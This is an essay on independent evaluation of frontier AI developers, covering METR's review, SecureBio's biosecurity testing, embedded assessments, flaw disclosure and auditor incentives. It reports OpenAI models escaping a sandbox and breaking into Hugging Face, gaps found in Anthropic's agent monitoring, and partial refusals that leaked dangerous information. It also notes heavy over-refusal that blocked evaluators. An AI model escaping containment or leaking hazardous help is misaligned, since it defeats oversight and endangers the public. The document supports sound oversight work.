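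METR also found two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model would automate it before fields such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, perhaps by comparing how models perform against experts in each field. Second, Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, even though progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction.

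METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. Much of the evidence that changed its mind came after the model's release, so the review supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than it supports Anthropic's decision to rely on that conclusion in February.

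### What changed, and what METR left out

The review led to two corrections to Anthropic's description of the survey. The report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five people it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no," and expected the company to correct this. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the software around the model, because omitting it made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

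These changes are small, but outsiders could not have suggested the first one from the public report. METR found the mistake only because it could ask what had happened to individual answers. It then published one review of the report as written and another that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections, so readers can see what the review achieved. METR (2026) had done much the same in March with its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The biosecurity board's critics had no such record and could only guess which of their comments had changed the board's draft.

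The larger problems remained. METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally, let respondents give any percentage or at least add an option such as "<1% chance," and describe how long each respondent had used the model. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of faster progress, such as how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and how much it spends on research. Anthropic could follow this advice only in later reports.

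Anthropic could veto METR's review because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It did not veto the review or redact any of it. While the review was under way, Anthropic let METR say so publicly, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive passages but not block a review.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of its internal evidence. It also did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research was a good early warning for those fields. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that the review covered biology, much as readers could mistake the SKIPJACK review for a verdict on Clipper.

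### Specialist reviews of biological risk

SecureBio has the expertise that METR lacked, and it has written about one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. It describes an arrangement in which an assessor sees all the confidential data behind a risk verdict, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes its own conclusions. This arrangement requires no new experiments, so it could suit a verdict like the one on CB-2, which rests mostly on expert opinion. The group that reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 from public evidence wanted at least this much outside review for major releases.

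SecureBio also tests models directly. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological filters off but the model's own refusals still in place. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any expert who had taken the test. It also beat the experts on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and dangerous human pathogens. It scored 53.2% on World-Class Bio, whose 96 questions cover knowledge that only a few specialists have.

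Refusals made the practical tasks harder to interpret. In one set of nine tasks, the model had to design proteins with specialised AI tools, and it refused so often on most of them that SecureBio could conclude little. Some refusals were also less safe than they looked, because the model declined a dangerous request and offered a harmless alternative, but then included information that partly answered the original request. In a simple tally of refusals, these responses would have counted as successes for the safeguards.

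Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. In one conversation the newer version proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until someone pointed it out. Two of the scientists could not find the limits of its knowledge in their own fields because it refused too many questions. SecureBio did not systematically try to get around the model's safeguards, so it did not know whether a determined user could. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

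SecureBio's public report shows how a reviewer can publish a finding while redacting its sensitive details. To illustrate the model's partial refusals, SecureBio quoted one answer but replaced the dangerous goal and the tool names with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see how the refusal failed without learning anything useful for making a weapon. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also includes sections on SecureBio's tests and on tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

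OpenAI gave SecureBio more access for the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the version OpenAI planned to launch and a "railfree" version, which had no filters and had not learned to refuse. Their results differed most clearly on a task that involved getting past the screening systems of companies that sell DNA. The launch version refused, while the railfree version set a new record, usually finding a known method that evaded one commercial system, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. If SecureBio had tested only the launch version, it could have reported that the model refused, but not what might happen if someone got past its refusals.

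OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio then tested its safeguards. The model answered 99% of harmless questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. The low refusal rate matters less while only trusted organisations can use the model. But SecureBio was testing safeguards that people were already relying on. It could not have done this properly with GPT-5.5 in April, because OpenAI had switched off the filters so that SecureBio could measure the model's abilities.

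A pre-release score also applies only to the version the reviewer tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, which SecureBio said was about nine percentage points better than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, well above the 53.2% that its April version scored. SecureBio may have retested the finished model or used a different set-up. In either case, anyone who relied on the April figure would have underestimated what the model could do.

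### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own rules

Reviewers have started to write down the terms on which they will work. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, and helped develop the forum's standard, AEF-1. SecureBio also explains how it applies the standard.

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for one without filters or safety training. It reports which versions it got, and says so if they were not enough.
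- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses any funding from the developer and refuses money that depends on the results.
- **Independence.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. On GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it.
- **Methods and results.** It publishes enough about its tests, tools and settings for readers to interpret the scores.
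- **Sensitive information.** It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers may point out confidential business information before publication, but they may not remove results because they look bad.

In principle, the last rule gives SecureBio more freedom than METR had under Anthropic's veto. SecureBio also tells readers whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. To decide what is dangerous, it uses a list of biological questions that it thinks models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. Using a list that existed before the review makes it harder to argue that an embarrassing result is too dangerous to publish.

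SecureBio has added its own rules to stop models from doing well on its tests by memorising them. It keeps some questions, called a holdout set, to itself. If a model scores 80% on questions that other organisations have seen and 55% on equally hard holdout questions, it was probably trained on the first set or something very like it. SecureBio also places canary strings in its tests, which are unique runs of characters that make leaked copies easy to find. METR also put one in its review of the February risk report.

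SecureBio prohibits developers from training their models on its tests. For its private tests, it withholds all the answers and reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular weak spots. This protects the tests but makes a score harder to challenge, because a company that suspects an error in the answer key can't easily prove it.

SecureBio promises to publish its own report beside the company's where it thinks disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody quotes its findings out of context, and to issue corrections if it finds a mistake or changes its mind. A developer that dislikes these promises can refuse to give SecureBio a model or choose another tester. SecureBio helped write some of the biological tests that Anthropic uses, so when it reviews Anthropic's evidence it may partly be judging its own work.

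### Working inside the company

Evaluators can't tell from testing a model over the internet whether the company checks its own staff's use of AI, or whether its filters are running on every platform. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices. Banks, nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and drug factories already admit inspectors in this way.

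Two 2026 pilots tested the idea on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several gaps the company had not known about. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

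METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, conducted the second pilot at OpenAI in July and August. During an internal test, OpenAI's models had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data, and when they found the records incomplete, they asked for a fuller set. But they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

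The pilots show that a few skilled people can find real problems quickly, but that what they find depends heavily on where they look. When the METR employee was examining Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, the biological filters on the contractor platforms had been off for about ten months. Nobody had asked METR to look at those platforms, because the pilot concerned Anthropic's own agents.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start.

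| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with a stated reason for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
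| When do assessments happen? | When the company chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
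| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or the government | A senior employee first, then the board or oversight body if the problem is serious or unresolved |

The measures in the last two rows would help outsiders most. The evaluators would keep control of their report, and the company could redact only a narrow range of sensitive information. The company would then have to publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. Neither METR's review of the February report nor SecureBio's tests came with a promise like that. At a later stage, Charnock and colleagues would also want evaluators to report serious problems to the government if the company's own oversight had failed.

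All three recommended subjects concern a company's internal use of AI, because the authors think those risks are urgent and the pilots have shown that outsiders can assess them. Reviewing biological safeguards would require a wider remit and different reviewers. An embedded biologist could find out which platforms run the classifiers, read a sample of blocked and unblocked conversations, and check whether the red-teamers' ratings match the answers they rated. The authors want evaluators to look beyond internal AI use eventually, and suggest that companies use several organisations if no single one has all the expertise.

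After the pilots, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea and proposed minimum conditions. Anthropic has since brought in evaluators including SecureBio, which matters because the March pilot did not cover biological risk.

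### The companies' objections

AI companies generally accept outside review but want to decide when it happens. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their joint safety body, describes a process in which a company's own teams assess first what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outsiders can support both stages "where appropriate" by confirming the company's claims, using independent methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar qualifications in their safety policies, and OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible."

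Governments have used stronger language than the companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The companies' wording is sensible for a minor update that nobody is worried about, but it also lets a company decide that review is inappropriate for the model that most needs it.

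Security is the companies' most serious objection to embedded assessments. An assessor working in the office may overhear plans unrelated to the review, and employees may tell the assessor about worries they have never raised with their managers. What the assessor learns could help a competitor, or an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues reply that remote testing also has security risks, because the company has to send login details over the internet to organisations whose defences may be weaker than its own.

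Other industries have found ways to let outsiders examine confidential material safely. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer, without taking copies away. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have inspected. If AI evaluators had to wait before joining a competitor of the company they evaluated, they might pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to join a competitor immediately.

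Escorts, narrow remits and locked rooms make evaluators less likely to leak anything, but also less likely to come across a problem nobody suspected. Finding such problems is one of the main reasons for working inside the company, so the companies' critics should take this drawback seriously. Logging what evaluators open and checking what they take out would interfere less with their work than deciding beforehand which systems they may see.

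Companies also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. After Capital One suffered a data breach, a federal court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report on the breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in could create similar evidence for its opponents to use, putting it at a disadvantage to competitors that refuse. This is an argument for requiring every company to undergo review, as some audit laws are beginning to do. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies will largely have to accept this risk, because a review that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

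They also suggest ways to make the risk easier to accept. It is reasonable to let a company check a draft for factual errors and publish a reply. But the exit clause they mention, which could let a company withdraw before the findings come out, goes too far. It would work much like the veto Anthropic held over METR's review, and readers would hear only about the reviews that companies were willing to finish.

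Finally, reviews take time because the company has to vet the evaluators, set up their computers and answer their questions, although it does most of this for any new employee. A missed problem can disrupt the company's work far more. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its development of models and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve, because few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators eventually, but acknowledge that existing ones may have to give up other work in the meantime, including testing new models before release. Biology has even fewer people to spare, and a virologist embedded at one company can't also spend the week before a launch testing another company's model.

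## Reporting channels open to uninvited researchers

A company has to find, vet and admit each outside reviewer, but anyone who uses its products may come across a flaw. Software companies have handled reports of flaws from strangers for decades, and AI developers have begun to copy their methods.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately, gives the people responsible time to fix it, and then makes it public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps with such reports. The steps below follow CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

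1. The finder sends a private report to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that the flaw is real, and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor writes and tests a repair, usually a patch to the software, and the finder may confirm that it works.
4. The finder and the vendor publish the flaw and the repair.
5. Users install the patch. Until they do, attackers can use the published details against them.

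A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in if the vendor doesn't answer or disagrees with the researcher, or if several vendors share the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that a leak becomes more likely the more people know the secret and the longer they have to keep it.

### Why a publication date makes vendors act

A flaw that customers don't know about does a vendor little harm, while repairing it takes engineers away from other work. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, learned this after more than a decade of letting vendors choose when to publish flaws. Vendors took over six months to repair many of them and never repaired some.

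Google Project Zero now gives vendors 90 days to repair a flaw, plus up to 14 more if a repair is nearly ready, and then publishes the flaw whether or not there is a repair. Vendors repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day extension, according to figures updated to July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019). Only the remaining 60 became public without a repair.

Vendors may have been patching faster anyway, so researchers have also compared published flaws with secret ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

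A blogger at Shape of Code reanalysed the team's data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) and found a smaller effect. Published flaws at first seemed to take longer to patch than secret ones, probably because people tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors patch those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger estimated that secret flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. Neither model fitted the data well. In the first model, publication made a large difference for minor flaws but only a small one for severe flaws, which vendors already had reason to patch.

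One objection to publishing an unrepaired flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that an attack usually needs several flaws and much more work, and that anyone able to do that work could probably find a flaw without the team's help.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. The money attracts researchers who would not otherwise look, and gives them a reason not to sell what they find. The company decides which flaws qualify and what researchers may say about them. OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional security flaws (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

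OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for general ways around their biological safeguards, but people must apply to take part. OpenAI asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. It offered $25,000 in April 2026, then raised the reward to $50,000 in July and made the programme permanent (OpenAI (2026)). Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*.

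Anthropic ran its first bounty on these classifiers with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, and opened an ongoing one in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic promised "substantial rewards" and invited experienced testers to apply. It withheld details of the threats it was guarding against and aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of a discovery.

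OpenAI has good reason to keep dangerous answers secret. But its agreement also stops a researcher from revealing that the company ignored a warning, which removes the pressure to act that disclosure deadlines rely on. Matt Blaze could publish the weakness he found in the Clipper system because he had signed no such agreement. A narrower agreement could keep the prompts and answers secret while letting the researcher publish the date of the report, the severity of the flaw, and whether the company had fixed it.

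### A proposal for AI flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model outside a bounty program often has no clear procedure for reporting it. In March 2025, 34 researchers proposed a procedure. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that many people who find such flaws tell nobody, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

The proposal includes a standard form on which the tester names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it violates. For bad answers, the tester also reports how often they appear, because a model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a request gets a dangerous answer 3% of the time. A company that tries it 20 times has a 0.97^20, or 54%, chance of seeing nothing wrong, and might dismiss an accurate report.

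Testers also need legal protection, since a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. The researchers want developers to promise not to take legal action against people who follow published testing rules. They want bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and a proper reporting system in place of the email address that many companies offer. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every developer and distributor it affects and decide how long to delay publication.

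By late 2026, companies and governments had adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI runs a safety bounty alongside its security bounty. HackerOne, which had supported the proposal (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*), introduced a framework in January 2026 to protect good-faith AI research. The framework is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), so it protects testers only at companies that adopt it.

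The EU's code of practice offers firmer protection. Companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, whether by suing them or by technical means such as closing their accounts. The companies can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. But they choose these evaluators from applicants, so the code offers much less to an outsider who happens to find a flaw.

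American states have concentrated on developers' duties. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). None protected people who use AI to look for flaws in other software, an activity related to testing the AI itself. Nobody appears to have set up the proposed coordination centre.

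### What is different about biology

A deadline puts pressure on a company only if it believes the finder will publish. A responsible biologist would not publish a working method for getting weapons advice from a model, and the company knows that. Project Zero's defence of publishing doesn't apply here, because someone who learned the method might need little further skill to use it. The biologist's report is itself an information hazard, so even sending it to the company by ordinary email may be a bad idea.

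Finders could still publish that a flaw exists. Since 2025, Project Zero has announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor it notified and when the deadline falls, without giving the technical details. It reasons that all complex software has flaws, so attackers learn almost nothing from the announcement. That is largely true of AI safeguards too. An announcement that a developer had left a serious flaw in its biological safeguards unrepaired for 60 days would embarrass the developer without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

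A flaw in one model often exists in others, because developers use similar methods. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. The security field faced this problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero gave the companies 216 days' notice, but the flaws still became public about a week before the planned date.

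Some flaws involving biological risks also can't be fixed quickly. A company can update a classifier on its own servers but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If the flaw comes from the model's training, the company may have to block a whole topic, even for virologists with good reasons to ask, until it can train a new version.

### Who could receive a biological report

No existing organisation is an ideal recipient for a report about a dangerous biological flaw in several companies' models.

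| Recipient | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can confirm the flaw and repair its own model | May not warn competitors or tell the public |
| CERT/CC | Has long experience of flaws that affect many vendors | Specialises in computer security, not biology |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws and threats | Belongs to the companies, and some developers are not members |
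| A government AI institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Can test several companies' models and consult government biologists | Usually can't order a repair |
| EU AI Office | Can require developers to reduce serious risks | Its powers cover only models on the EU market |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public | The legal definition mostly covers harm that has already happened |

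A government institute seems the best first choice for receiving reports. It doesn't compete with any developer, and it can ask biologists with security clearances how dangerous a reported flaw is. It would need a secure way for strangers to contact it and a rule that it will warn every affected developer it can identify. It should also publish how many serious reported flaws remain unrepaired and for how long, so that companies can't rely on secrecy to avoid acting.

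### When reports outrun repairs

A reporting channel also needs enough people to check reports and fix flaws. AI has made this harder in software, where Anthropic is now one of the largest senders of reports. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws. The search includes open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The company publishes a ledger of many of its findings.

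Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. Poireault (2026) gives the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Valid, but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
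| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic had marked as fixed only about 4% of the flaws it had reported. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity notes that the company had recorded just 15 more fixes since early September, while its total findings had grown by almost 12,000, to 37,966.

That picture is somewhat too bleak. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that Anthropic's own dashboard listed 629 flaws as patched, including the 217, which raises the patched share to about one in eight. More than half of the open entries were added to the ledger after early September, so many maintainers had probably had less than 90 days to fix them. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertises its products in the same article. KIberblick runs its own, much smaller AI search for flaws. It checks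 every flaw before reporting it and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

Anthropic doesn't have enough people to check the flaws it finds. It said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the work of checking to the maintainers. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Since late October, the team has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it gets so many reports from all sources.

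Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its deadlines from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company argues that a flaw one model can find will probably not stay secret for long, because another model will find it. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. But Zorz (2026) noted in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some serious flaws had already passed the old deadline without a public report. A deadline can overcome a vendor's reluctance but not a shortage of volunteer time. Project Zero had recorded about 2,100 flaws after eleven years, and Anthropic reported more than twice as many in seven months.

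A channel for biological flaws could fill up in the same way, since anyone can ask a model to write a plausible report and few people are qualified to judge one. The recipient could ask a technician to try to reproduce each reported flaw, then pass only the confirmed cases to a biologist.

### Employees' disclosures

Some failures are almost invisible from outside, such as the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms. Employees who notice such failures need to be able to report them without losing their jobs.

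California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or appropriate managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law doesn't protect contractors, or an engineer on an unrelated team who notices that a filter is off. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, do protect contractors.

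## Choosing, paying and protecting outside reviewers

AI companies usually choose their own outside reviewers, sometimes pay them, and decide how much to show them. A company can use these powers to get a more favourable review even if everyone involved is honest.

### How an honest review can mislead

Biosecurity experts disagree so widely that a company could easily find a well-qualified one who sincerely thinks its model is safe. It could also consult several reviewers and publish only the report it likes best. If any honest reviewer has a 50% chance of raising a serious objection, a company that consults four has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5^4) of getting at least one report with no serious objection. The reviewer who wrote the published report may not know about the other three.

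A company can also influence an outside review by asking reviewers a narrow question. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, treats independence as a matter of degree that depends partly on whether the developer controls which systems reviewers examine and what they may ask. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of some hiring software, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell which employers were breaking it.

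Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer who writes "we found no serious problems" after five days may be telling the truth, but would probably have found more in five weeks. The UK's AI Safety Institute raised this problem in *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model to gain time. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests.

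A reviewer who gets the same fee for any verdict may still hope the company will hire them again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers also need the company's goodwill to see its next model, which puts pressure on unpaid reviewers as well. A confidentiality agreement can also hide what a reviewer found. If a report doesn't mention a safeguard, readers can't tell whether the reviewer thought it was sound, never looked at it, or had promised not to discuss it.

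*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes a dilemma that reviewers also face when a company refuses them evidence. If they make their best guess about the risk, a company with bad news gains by hiding it. If they mark the company down for secrecy, their score no longer shows how risky they think it is. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

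Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold it against a company if it refuses to provide evidence without good reason. Accountants can instead issue a disclaimer, in which they explain what evidence they lacked and decline to give an opinion. A disclaimer seems better for a risk verdict because it reveals the refusal without implying that the auditor has measured the risk.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay for ratings

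A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, so an agency can be generous without stating anything false. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the expected fee was high or the bond was weak, which gave it more reason to please the issuer. Paying issuers may also give an agency better information, but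 that should lower some ratings as well as raise others.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. In the final law, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut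 their pollution.

The team introduced these changes together, so it can't separate the effect of the pooled money from that of the repeat measurements. AI companies could copy the pooled money more easily, because repeating an expert's judgment is a weaker check than measuring a chimney's smoke again. Two experts who disagree about whether a model has reached CB-2 may both have done their work properly.

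### What each remedy prevents, and what it costs

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed funding and ties | Readers mistaking a paid or friendly reviewer for a disinterested one | The bias remains, and readers have to guess how large it is |
| Pooled or public funding | Reviewers depending on one company's fees | Someone has to collect and distribute the money, and the company still controls access |
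| Assignment by a third body | Companies picking agreeable reviewers or shopping around | The reviewer may lack the right skills |
| Accreditation | Unqualified or careless reviewers | It can exclude newcomers and reward box-ticking |
| Cooling-off periods | Reviewers favouring a past or future employer | Scarce people have to sit out |
| Editorial control for the reviewer | Companies blocking or softening findings | The reviewer may misjudge what is dangerous to publish |
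| Protection from lawsuits | Companies silencing critics with legal threats | Blanket protection would also shield careless reviewers |

Accountants often limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% of annual fees, but doubt that AI auditors could meet them, because there are so few large developers. A firm can also be lenient with a client whose fees are far below the limit. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, over half of it for work other than auditing. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, but it mattered much more to the partners who handled the account.

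The consultancy Accenture would pass an income test just as easily. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. If Anthropic paid Accenture $1 billion in fees over those five years, it would add only about 0.3% to Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a harsh report on Claude could embarrass it in front of those clients. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither is available yet.

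Cooling-off periods reduce the number of available experts, which is a serious drawback in a small field. If people switched between AI companies and auditors after every two years of work, and had to wait a year each time, a third of them would be waiting at any moment. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees join an audit for a specific technical task, but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

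Reviewers need legal protection from a company that dislikes their findings, but they should still be liable for careless work. Investors can sue accountants over a negligent audit, which gives accountants a reason to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protection only for auditors who follow established good practice.

### The 2026 proposals

More than 40 people signed *Frontier AI Auditing*, which came out in January. They want private auditors to check companies' safety claims using confidential evidence, while a public body sets the standards and can discipline the auditors. They model that body on the board Congress created after Enron to oversee accountants. They define four levels of assurance, from a review that relies heavily on what the company says to one that could catch a determined attempt to deceive. The top two are not yet feasible.

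The paper lists insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of payment for auditors, but does not recommend how to pay them. It calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It favours looking more closely at insurers and regulators, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That incentive works less well for pandemics, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether an outbreak would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Two of the paper's authors work at a company that insures AI, and several others work for organisations that evaluate it, so some of them could gain if companies adopted the plan.

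In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through fees that companies opt into, and assign them to audits. This would change both how auditors are paid and how they are selected, and the evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat supports both changes. The weakness is that a company that expects a critical auditor can decline to opt in unless a law requires it to take part. The proposal also relies on federal oversight, although its authors think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

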